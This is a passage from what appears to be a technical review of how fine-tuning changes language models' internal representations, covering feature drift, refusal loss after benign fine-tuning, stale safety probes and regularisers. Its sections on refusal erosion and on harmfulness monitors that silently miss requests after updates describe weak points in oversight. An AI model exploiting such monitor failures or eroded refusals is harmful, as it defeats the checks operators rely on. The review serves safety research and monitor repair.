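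The overlap between runs is stronger evidence that the change is real. If each run had replaced a different 300 connections, two runs would differ in almost 600. They differ in only about 185, so about 70% of the replacements must be the same in both. Some of this overlap is expected, because any run can easily lose connections that barely make the top 10,000.

The results for other kinds of training were less clear. Chen and colleagues tested DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, for 12, 29 and 60 steps. After 12 and 60 steps, three of the four models were further from the original than any two were from each other, but after 29 steps only one was. After a light form of reinforcement learning, none of the five models was, even though they had improved at the task. Reinforcement learning could still have changed the features in the same way in every run, if that change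 was no larger than the differences between runs. The DPO runs also used a tenth of the SFT learning rate, so comparing them with SFT doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Building the same graph on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as using a new random seed. An earlier version of the analysis mixed two types of processor and suggested that the effect of DPO grew with longer training, a claim that Chen and colleagues withdrew.

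Chen and colleagues also tested whether the changed connections reflected a changed computation. Corrupting the features found only in the SFT graph affected the SFT model's output 12 times as much on average as corrupting similar random features, so these features were important. But their effect relative to that of features found only in the original graph was smaller in the SFT model than in the original model, the opposite of what would be expected if SFT had created a new mechanism. This happened in two of three versions of the test, and the third failed a quality check. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the pattern of active features changed.

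Few other studies of features include repeated runs, and some draw conclusions from very few models. *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, self-published by Blackwell, compared internal change with output change in 12 LoRA runs on Llama models. At 70 billion parameters, advertising copy caused the largest internal change and the smallest change in output, while instruction data did the reverse. Blackwell reports a correlation of −0.80 between the two kinds of change and concludes that internal change does not track output change in large models. But this correlation rests on four models, and a third of all possible orderings of four points would give one at least as strong (two-sided p = 0.33). Across all 12 runs the correlation was +0.71, but this could be because both kinds of change tended to be greater in larger models.

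### Traces of a narrow training set

Chen and colleagues point out that their SFT signature may partly reflect their narrow training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied this effect in 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers had fine-tuned these models for unusual purposes, such as teaching them false facts about baking or getting them to give risky financial advice.

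They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. This average difference $\bar\delta$ contained information about the training data. Translating it into words gave "Culinary" for the baking model, and adding it to the model's hidden states made the model write text resembling its training documents. An AI agent with this information identified at least the general topic or purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only send prompts to the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts.

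To find out what the trace does, Minder and colleagues removed it. They replaced the part of each hidden state that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\, h_{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models, so the trace had been improving those predictions. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models and got slightly worse in the Gemma model, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced other directions.

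This is better evidence of harm than a low similarity score, because it comes from an intervention. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions towards that subject whatever the text. This would also lower the loss on held-out documents from the same set, since they share the subject, so the harm appears only on other text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Even one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced it substantially. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the general topic. Mixing also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well, and the other two models slightly less well. Training a model for general chat left little or no detectable trace, so results from narrow fine-tuning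 may exaggerate what happens in broader SFT.

### Whether rank gives a warning

If hidden states change before performance visibly drops, a simple statistic might warn developers in time. A popular candidate is the effective number of directions in which hidden states vary. Researchers on image models often found that damaged representations collapse into fewer directions, so a falling rank became a sign of trouble. Wang tested this in Qwen3-0.6B with two common statistics. Put the hidden states into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure its size along each direction. Then

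$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \quad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \quad q_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which for centred data are proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. Two equally strong directions give a value of 2 for both statistics. If the singular values are 3 and 1, RankMe is 1.75 and the effective rank $r_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.38, because squaring gives more weight to the stronger direction. At a middle layer of the unmodified model, one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance, so the effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. It could hardly have fallen any further. Wang therefore rescaled every hidden state to the same length before computing the statistics.

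Wang then damaged the model on purpose, with three random seeds for each method. Training it repeatedly on the same eight examples raised its loss on held-out text by 75% compared with normal fine-tuning. Centred RankMe, which first subtracts the average hidden state, rose from 813 to 878, and the effective rank rose from 175 to 329. Anyone who treated a high rank as healthy would have judged the worst model to be the best. A learning rate 15 times too high also damaged the model, but centred RankMe fell, while RankMe without centring rose in two of three runs.

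A monitor could instead respond to movement in either direction. Wang built one from five such statistics, set its thresholds on two seeds and tested it on the third, using runs that branched off from a normally trained model. It detected all nine damaged runs within 60 steps, but it gave an earlier warning than the held-out loss in only one, by 10 steps. It also raised a false alarm in all three healthy runs.

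Three of the nine runs resemble the case where a model succeeds at its new task but loses something else. Wang fine-tuned the model on GSM8K with a high learning rate. Its loss on unseen GSM8K problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, but its loss on the earlier instruction data rose from 2.58 to 2.98. A developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed this rise. The monitor detected it, but measuring loss on the old kind of data did so 10 to 50 steps sooner. Because that measurement detected the damage in every case, we can't tell from the experiment whether rank could reveal damage that no such test detects.

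*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) reports an earlier warning in a different setting, where a model is trained repeatedly on its own generated text. In five runs with a small language model, the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how varied they are, fell below half its starting value a median of two rounds before perplexity reached five times its lowest value, the paper's threshold for collapse. Part of this lead comes from setting that threshold so high. In a similar run with GPT-2, entropy passed its threshold in round 4, when perplexity had already doubled from 23 to 50. Entropy is a property of the outputs, so measuring it doesn't require access to hidden states. Ordinary SFT trains on fixed examples instead of the model's own earlier text, so the same sequence may not occur there.

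## Whether the lost function is erased or only bypassed

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something it used to do, its layers may no longer compute what the behaviour needs, or they may still compute it while later steps no longer use the result. The model can fail in the same way in both cases, but it has to relearn an erased function, whereas a little training may be enough to reconnect a bypassed one.

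### Harmful requests that remain detectable

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken these refusals. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 training steps on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and responses, it starts writing a plan. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the hidden states of models fine-tuned this way still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

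They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Three LoRA runs for each pairing of model and dataset gave 120 fine-tuned models, and training all the weights of two models gave another 18. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused nearly all of these cases. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that the mathematics problems in GSM8K weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B.

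Before fine-tuning, the researchers fitted linear probes for harmfulness at every layer, both at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and opens the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second position. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models, using 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests held out from fitting.

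The AUC was close to 1 almost everywhere, so they also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average probe score of each group and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. A retention of 1 means that the probe separates the groups as well as it did before fine-tuning. These are the medians for layers in the second half of the models:

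| Position and probe | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of request, frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| End of template, frozen probe | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| End of template, retrained probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| End of template, frozen probe for request length | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In models with weakened refusal, the hidden states at that position typically moved by about half the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, but this didn't bring the two groups closer together along the probe's direction.

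At the end of the template, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests did not move. The frozen probe's AUC was still at least 0.981, so the signal there was weaker but still present. Retraining the probe recovered roughly half the lost separation, which suggests that the signal had partly changed direction and partly shrunk.

Some of this change is not specific to harmfulness, since a probe for request length also lost separation at the end of the template. But the harmfulness signal followed refusal much more closely. In each of the eight models, every run that weakened refusal had lower retention of the signal than every run that preserved refusal. For request length, this held in only two models. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between retention of the harmfulness signal and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87.

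The probes may have relied partly on style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from other collections, models with weakened refusal kept most of the signal at the end of the request (median retention 0.84) but much less at the end of the template (0.46).

### When the signal and the behaviour change

Cao and colleagues also tested one LoRA run per combination of model and dataset at several points during training. These are the medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal:

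| Training steps | Retention at end of template | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 25 | 0.50 | 9 points |
| 50 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| 100 | 0.46 | 20 points |
| 200 | 0.45 | 22 points |

The first 25 steps (200 training examples) accounted for most of the signal loss but less than half of the rise in compliance. Retention at the end of the request stayed near 1 throughout.

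We would expect this order if the weaker signal caused the compliance, but the order doesn't prove that it did. If a model refuses whenever some internal score is above a threshold, the score can fall a long way before the answer changes. Results for individual requests fit this account. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models complied with had fallen to a median of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused. The relation isn't strict, since a model still refused one request that had fallen to 0.30.

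### Testing whether the model uses the signal

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The model might never have used the information that the probe reads at the end of the request, in which case its survival tells us little about refusal. To find out, researchers would have to change the signal and check whether refusal changes. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $\bar h$ is the average hidden state for harmless requests, they could replace each hidden state $h$ with

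$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

This edit changes the activations only along $w$, giving a harmful request the probe score of an average harmless one. If the original model then refuses much less often, and a change of the same size in a random direction has no such effect, the original model uses the signal. The next step would be to strengthen the signal in the fine-tuned model. If refusals don't return, the connection between the signal and the answer has probably failed. The researchers should edit all the tokens of the request, because later layers could otherwise get the same information from an unedited token.

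In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, then copied hidden states from each model before this training into the fine-tuned model. They measured the refusal margin at the first token of the answer, which is the highest refusal-token score minus the highest compliance-token score. Copying the final layer's hidden state restored 96.9% of the original margin.

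Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so copying that layer's hidden state would restore the margin wherever the damage had occurred. The restoration is therefore weak evidence for Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the final layer is the main cause of the failure. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers had changed too. The change also affects earlier layers. In five of Cao and colleagues' eight models, the harmfulness signal at the end of the template had already weakened by the middle of the network.

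Refusal was easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, one version of the Llama model gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful requests, up from 0%. Training it on ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. Starting its answers with an apology, without any further training, reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

This suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests, but it doesn't show that the old refusal mechanism survived. The right comparison would be a model that had never learned to refuse, which might also learn quickly from ten examples. An apology also makes a refusal the natural continuation of almost any answer, even one to a harmless request. The damage extended beyond refusal, since the same model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 52.5%.

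*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that could test this more directly. The repair writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, with no further training. If this restores refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones, the rest of the refusal mechanism must still work.

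### Probes that stop working when the signal moves

Harmful fine-tuning can rotate a model's internal harmfulness signal itself. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, found that the direction distinguishing harmful requests rotated by 54.4 degrees on average. A probe aligned with the old direction would pick up only about 58% of a movement along the new one.

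Suppose fine-tuning turns each hidden state $h$ into $h' = Mh$ for some matrix $M$, and the original probe has weights $w$. If $M$ is invertible, as a rotation is, a retrained probe with weights $w' = (M^{-1})^\top w$ gives the original score, since $w'\cdot h' = w\cdot h$. If $M$ instead sets the relevant direction to zero and nothing else in the hidden state carries the same information, no new probe can recover that information.

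Duan's experiments on frozen monitors mostly resemble the recoverable case. After LoRA, the probes' AUC often dropped, and 13.75% of the probes fell below 0.70, the level Duan had set in advance for calling a probe unusable. In 42 cases, Duan retrained probes on the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Compressing the models without training them rarely harmed the probes, and AUC stayed at or above 0.70 in all 840 tests.

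A retrained probe could succeed by using a different feature that predicts the same label. Duan's second repair makes this less likely because it keeps the old probe unchanged. It runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, fits a map $A$ from the new hidden states $h'$ to approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to $Ah'$. A fixed map cannot add information about the prompt that is missing from $h'$, so if the old probe works again, the signal was still in $h'$.

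This repaired all 111 stale cases in the test, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. Probes that detect personal information far exceeded this standard, with their AUC returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse.

Monitors usually have to keep false alarms rare, so their protection depends on how many harmful prompts they catch at a low false-alarm rate. That number can fall a lot even when AUC falls only slightly. Across all of Duan's updates, the median AUC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-alarm rate they caught a median of 10 fewer harmful prompts per 100. The typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger, because these medians include the compressed models.

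Keeping a probe's old alarm threshold can cause it to miss harmful requests. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusal, the probe at the end of the template still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, but with its original threshold it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. It never flagged a harmless request, so the operator would see fewer alarms and no obvious errors.

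To refit a probe, the operator needs labelled examples and access to the new model's hidden states. Duan's map needs no labels, but the operator must have kept the old model and run both models on the same prompts. Probing at a better token position may avoid some of this work. Duan read the hidden state at the end of the formatted prompt, which is roughly where Cao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal least stable. A harmfulness probe at the end of the request itself might have needed less repair.

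### A loss that appears in only one mode

Fine-tuning a model on responses written by a different model can lower its accuracy on difficult mathematics problems, even if the responses are ordinary chat. Researchers trained several student models on other models' answers to Alpaca prompts. The students mostly kept their accuracy on MMLU and instruction-following tests, but some became much less accurate on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which require long written solutions. Responses from stronger models could also cause the loss, so imitating a weaker model's mistakes doesn't fully explain it.

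The researchers then trained students on a mixture of examples. Half had a mode A label in the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) and a response in the student's own style. The other half had a mode B label and a response from the other model. After training, the students' accuracy on mathematics fell in mode B but not in mode A. Both modes used the same weights, so the training could not have destroyed the ability to solve these problems, and had instead changed how the students responded when the label was mode B.

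This test is limited as evidence about ordinary fine-tuning on another model's responses, because the mode A examples may have protected the model's ability during training and ordinary fine-tuning has no such examples. But the researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning also left much of the ability recoverable. Training afterwards on a small number of the student's own earlier chat responses, which were unrelated to the test problems, usually restored most of its mathematics performance. Starting a solution with text from the original model also helped.

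The student probably lost accuracy because it learned to write in a style in which it reasons badly. Qwen3 models trained only on responses without reasoning lost less accuracy when they were allowed to reason during the test. The recovery wasn't always complete. Giving one student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap with the original model but did not close it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model became less accurate in both modes when the researchers trained all its weights instead of using LoRA, so the separation between modes isn't a general rule.

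### The wrapper and enhancement findings

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves old abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper", a small change that transforms the output of an existing ability. In one experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a.

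The model could solve the new task without learning to count b, by counting the a's and adding one. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's and the wrapper is $g(n) = n + 1$, the correct answer is $g(f(x))$. The fine-tuned model was accurate on new strings where this rule holds and did badly on strings where it doesn't. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from its intermediate layers.

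These results came from fine-tuning at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining average, probes for the old count became less accurate in this setting, so the old computation had started to change. Relearning was also slower than the term "wrapper" suggests. The fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, compared with 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count b's.

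Jain and colleagues also trained models on simple children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories at the start of this last stage, and in 44% and 56% after 30 steps. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The ten-example recovery of refusal has no comparison of this kind.

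In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a larger model, for an ability that fine-tuning improved. The model had to remember which of seven boxes held an object, for example by completing "Box F contains the" after reading sentences such as "The apple is in Box F". The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that performed this task. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average.

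| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Original 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. The old circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning, and in the two arithmetic models it worked better than before. Those models' own circuits had grown to 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

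Prakash and colleagues then tested whether the original model, Llama-7B, could use the improved signals. They took the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name in the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, and copied them into Llama-7B while it processed the same text. This alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models.

The findings on refusal and on the two modes fit this earlier view, as does Duan's evidence that most signals move rather than disappear. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with it. They argue that earlier studies chose tasks the pretrained model could already do fairly well, where there is little need for fine-tuning to build anything new. On arithmetic tasks that their models did badly before fine-tuning, the connections between circuit components changed much more than the components themselves.

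The findings may conflict less than they appear to. A component stays in a circuit as long as it keeps one important connection, so components will tend to change less than connections. Also, Wang and colleagues counted changed connections, whereas Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still worked. A model could rewire much of its circuit and still pass that test. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report such a test for their chemistry circuit.

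Boursier and Flammarion's experiment is harder to reconcile with the wrapper view. Even a newly trained output layer could not restore their network's performance on the old task, so the old ability had not survived intact under a wrapper.

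## Penalties that hold hidden states near their pretrained values

An internal regulariser tries to stop fine-tuning from damaging old abilities in the first place. The most direct kind adds the squared distance between the new and the pretrained hidden states to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{l \in S} \bigl\lVert h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x) - h^{(l)}_{\theta_0}(x) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

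Here $\theta_0$ denotes the frozen pretrained weights, $D$ is the set of inputs on which the developer compares the two models, and $S$ is the set of chosen layers. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary SFT, and if it is very large, the hidden states in $S$ can hardly change on inputs in $D$.

The penalty applies to all drift, including harmless drift. It can prevent degradation only indirectly, by keeping the hidden states close to ones that worked before.

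### The two-feature example with a penalty

The two-feature model, $f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$, started with perfect pretrained weights $b = (1, 1)$ and an untrained head $v = 0$. Ordinary fine-tuning on the single example $(1, 0)$ ended with $b_1 = 1.272$ and $v = 0.786$, so the model output 0.786 instead of 1 on the unseen input $(0, 1)$.

The hidden state in this model is the sum in brackets. On the training input it equals $b_1$, so the penalised loss is

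$$(v b_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(b_1 - 1)^2 .$$

Both terms are zero only when $b_1 = 1$ and $v = 1$. Training ends there for any $\lambda$ above zero, and the model then correctly outputs 1 at $(0, 1)$.

The size of $\lambda$ still affects how long this takes. If $\lambda$ is very small, the weights first come close to the unpenalised solution and then move back towards $(1, 1)$ over a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. A developer who stops training as soon as the error is close to zero would then get little benefit from the penalty.

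The penalty works perfectly here because the pretrained features were already perfect. If pretraining had left $b_2 = 0.5$ instead, training would still end with $b_1 = 1$ and $v = 1$, so the model would answer 0.5 at $(0, 1)$. That is better than the 0.39 it would give without the penalty, but the flaw in the pretrained feature remains.

A flaw in the other feature is worse. With $b = (0.5, 1)$, the penalty holds $b_1$ at 0.5, so the head $v$ has to grow to 2 to fit the training example, which makes the answer at $(0, 1)$ equal 2. Ordinary fine-tuning would have raised $b_1$ to 1.06 and $v$ to 0.94, giving an answer of 0.94. Here the penalty turns a small error into a large one because it stops training from repairing the weak feature.

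### Choosing the layers, the inputs and the allowed changes

A language model's output depends only on its last hidden state and the output matrix. If the penalty kept the last hidden state exactly at its pretrained value, the model could learn only by changing the output matrix. Penalising changes to an earlier layer's hidden states does not stop later layers from using those states differently.

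Hidden states usually move furthest in the last layers, as Zhao and colleagues found. An unweighted sum of squared distances over all layers would therefore mostly penalise changes in the last layers, even if the developer wanted to protect the middle ones.

Comparing hidden states with those of the pretrained model requires no labels, so $D$ can contain any text. Most methods use the fine-tuning inputs because these already pass through the model. The penalty then restricts hidden states on other inputs only through the weights they share with the fine-tuning inputs.

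Developers can also permit changes that lose no information. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, proposed a more general penalty called REPINA:

$$R(\theta) = \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_{x \in D} \bigl\lVert h_{\theta_0}(x) - \phi(h_\theta(x)) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The function $\phi$ is chosen from a set $\Phi$ to map each new hidden state as closely as possible to the old one. If $\Phi$ contains only the identity function, this is the original penalty. If $\Phi$ contains all linear functions, rotating the hidden states adds no penalty, because another rotation undoes it. A very flexible $\phi$, such as a deep network, could reconstruct the old hidden states from very little remaining information, so the penalty would be weak.

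The two-feature example shows how this choice depends on the inputs. Suppose $\phi$ can rescale the hidden state and $D$ contains only the training input. Dividing by 1.272 restores the distorted hidden state, so the penalty is zero. If $D$ also contains $(0, 1)$, no single rescaling can correct both hidden states, because one has grown and the other hasn't. The penalty is then zero only if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are equal. In that case, both hidden states may still change by the same factor, but the model answers the unseen input correctly.

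*Proxy-FDA* (2025), which studies image models, makes the penalty flexible in a different way. Matching every hidden state point by point can be too strict, so the method instead penalises changes in which examples are near neighbours. The paper reports significantly less forgetting as a result.

### Penalties on weights and on outputs

A developer can also keep the model close to its old self by penalising changes in its weights or outputs:

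$$\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad \sum_{x \in D} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

The plain weight penalty applies equally to all weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each squared change by $F_i$, an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions. The KL penalty compares output probabilities instead of weights. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) compares versions of all three with a hidden-state penalty, using a model that retrieves suitable skills for an AI agent.

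These penalties allow different changes. If training rotates all the hidden states and adjusts every layer to match, the outputs stay the same and the KL penalty is zero, while the penalties on weights and hidden states can be large. The KL penalty also allows any harmful internal change that doesn't change the outputs on $D$. A weight penalty applies whatever the input, but two weight changes of equal size can affect the hidden states very differently. EWC corrects for this only roughly.

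In the two-feature example, a weight penalty on $b$ would work as well as the hidden-state penalty. If the weight penalty also covered the head, it would pull $v$ back towards 0 and the model would no longer fit its training example. An output penalty would not help, because the untrained head makes all the old outputs zero. Language models usually keep their pretrained output matrix, so their old outputs are a more useful reference.

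*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) trains the model towards a target partway between its current output probabilities and those of a frozen reference model, and recomputes the target as the model changes. This limits how far the outputs can move in each step but doesn't directly limit changes to the hidden states.

### Early results on text and image classifiers

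The early work on these penalties used text and image classifiers, which are much smaller than current language models. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, introduced a method called R3F to stop fine-tuning from degrading pretrained representations. It penalises changes in the output when a little random noise $z$ is added to the input vectors:

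$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R3F}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+z)) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x+z)\,\Vert\,p(x))\bigr],$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's output distribution. The pretrained hidden states don't appear in this formula. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected that a model with smoother outputs would make smaller changes to its representations, so R3F protects them only indirectly.

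R3F raised RoBERTa-large's median score, taken over ten random seeds per method, on five of seven language-understanding tasks. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the score rose from 92.5 to 95.1. The median was unchanged on one task and fell from 96.9 to 96.2 on SST-2, a set of film reviews. In a test of transfer from English to 14 other languages, the average over all 15 rose from 80.9% to 81.2%.

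To measure damage, the researchers fine-tuned a model on SST-2, froze it, and trained a new linear layer for each of six other tasks. Standard fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six. The best results came from either R3F or a variant that also limits how sharply the output layer responds to changes in its input. The researchers used this test instead of measuring distance from the old hidden states because that distance can grow without any loss of information.

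Razdaibiedina and colleagues later ran a similar test with a different model, BERT-large, and found no such benefit from R3F. They also tested two versions of their own penalty on 13 tasks. One version compared the hidden states directly at layer 5, 10 or 20 of the model's 24. The other applied it to the top layer and used a small neural network as $\phi$. These are the average scores (SciTail, which is about whether one sentence follows from another, has a large effect on them):

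| Training method | All 13 tasks | Without SciTail | New linear layer on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.2 | 82.0 | 39.4 |
| R3F | 82.5 | 82.2 | 38.5 |
| Weight penalty | 83.6 | 82.7 | 43.2 |
| REPINA, direct comparison | 84.0 | 83.2 | 48.1 |
| REPINA, small network | 84.4 | 83.5 | 47.1 |

On SciTail, standard fine-tuning scored 71.6 and the second version of REPINA scored 94.8. Without that task, REPINA's improvement over standard fine-tuning falls from about 3 points to between 1 and 1.5. Its advantage over a simple weight penalty is less than 1 point.

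The last column gives stronger evidence that the penalty preserves useful information. After fine-tuning on one task, the researchers froze the model and trained a new linear layer for each of the 12 others. REPINA scored 8 to 9 points higher than standard fine-tuning. Because the linear layer is new, drift that only rearranged the information would not have lowered the score much. However, the comparison doesn't include the original BERT-large, so we can't tell how much of the damage REPINA prevented.

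Closeness to the pretrained model also can't be the whole explanation, because another method, which erases the top few layers before fine-tuning, scored 44.0 in the same test, slightly higher than the weight penalty.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues also measured how many directions the hidden states occupy, treating a wider spread as a sign of health. On one measure, the version with the small network scored about the same as standard fine-tuning (91 against 92), even though its new linear layers did much better. This agrees with Wang's finding that such statistics are unreliable signs of damage.

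When hidden states were compared directly, penalising changes to an intermediate layer worked better than penalising changes to the top one. Layer 5 was best for small training sets and layer 20 for large ones. The direct version was also tested on data that differed from the training set, such as film reviews from another source. Accuracy rose slightly on all four pairs of datasets, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

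The main work on images, by Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Can Cripple Your Foundation Model; Preserving Features May Be the Solution*, used CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million images with captions. They fine-tuned its image part on ten classification datasets, including cars, textures, traffic signs and satellite photos. For each other dataset $D$, they then measured

$$\Delta_{\text{LP}} = A_{\text{LP}}(f_\theta, D) - A_{\text{LP}}(f_{\theta_0}, D),$$

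where $A_{\text{LP}}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the frozen features. Unlike the REPINA comparison, this includes the pretrained model, so a negative value means that fine-tuning has made the features less useful for that dataset.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared six existing ways of fine-tuning. Training on satellite photos raised accuracy on those photos but lowered it on nearly all the other datasets. Methods that penalised distance from the original weights lost the least accuracy. This suggested keeping the model close to its original state, and the researchers found that measuring closeness by features worked much better than measuring it by weights.

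Their method, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between old and new features taken from several depths of the network. Matching only the last layer was not effective. They report that on the ten datasets, LDIFS significantly reduced the loss on other tasks without lowering accuracy on the new one. When they trained a model on three tasks in a row, LDIFS also reduced forgetting more than the alternatives did.

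### Protecting part of each weight matrix

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests a current penalty on language models, but it constrains weights and leaves the hidden states free to change. Any weight matrix can be written as $W_0 = U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. The matrix takes the part of its input along each column of $V$, multiplies it by a number in $\Sigma$ called a singular value, and writes the result along the matching column of $U$. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the $k$ directions with the largest singular values, $U_k$ and $V_k$, and adds

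$$\lambda \sum_{W} \bigl\lVert U_k^\top (W - W_0)\,V_k \bigr\rVert_F^2$$

to the loss, summed over the chosen weight matrices.

This penalises a change only if it takes input from one protected direction and writes to another. The standard setting is $k = 768$, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the protected block has about 3.5% as many entries as the full matrix. If $k$ is zero, the method becomes ordinary SFT, and if $k$ covers every direction, the method becomes a plain weight penalty. The largest directions are protected because changes there tend to affect the loss more. In the first attention layer, the top 5% of the block contained about 20% of the squared gradients.

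The penalty is weaker against some rotations than the method's name suggests. If training tilts one protected output direction by 20 degrees towards an unprotected one, the entry for that direction in the protected block falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\cos 20^\circ = 0.94\sigma$. The penalty counts only about 3% of the squared change in the matrix, because nearly all of the change lies outside the block. It counts rotations among the protected directions in full. Even so, the leading directions rotated less in the experiments than they did with ordinary SFT.

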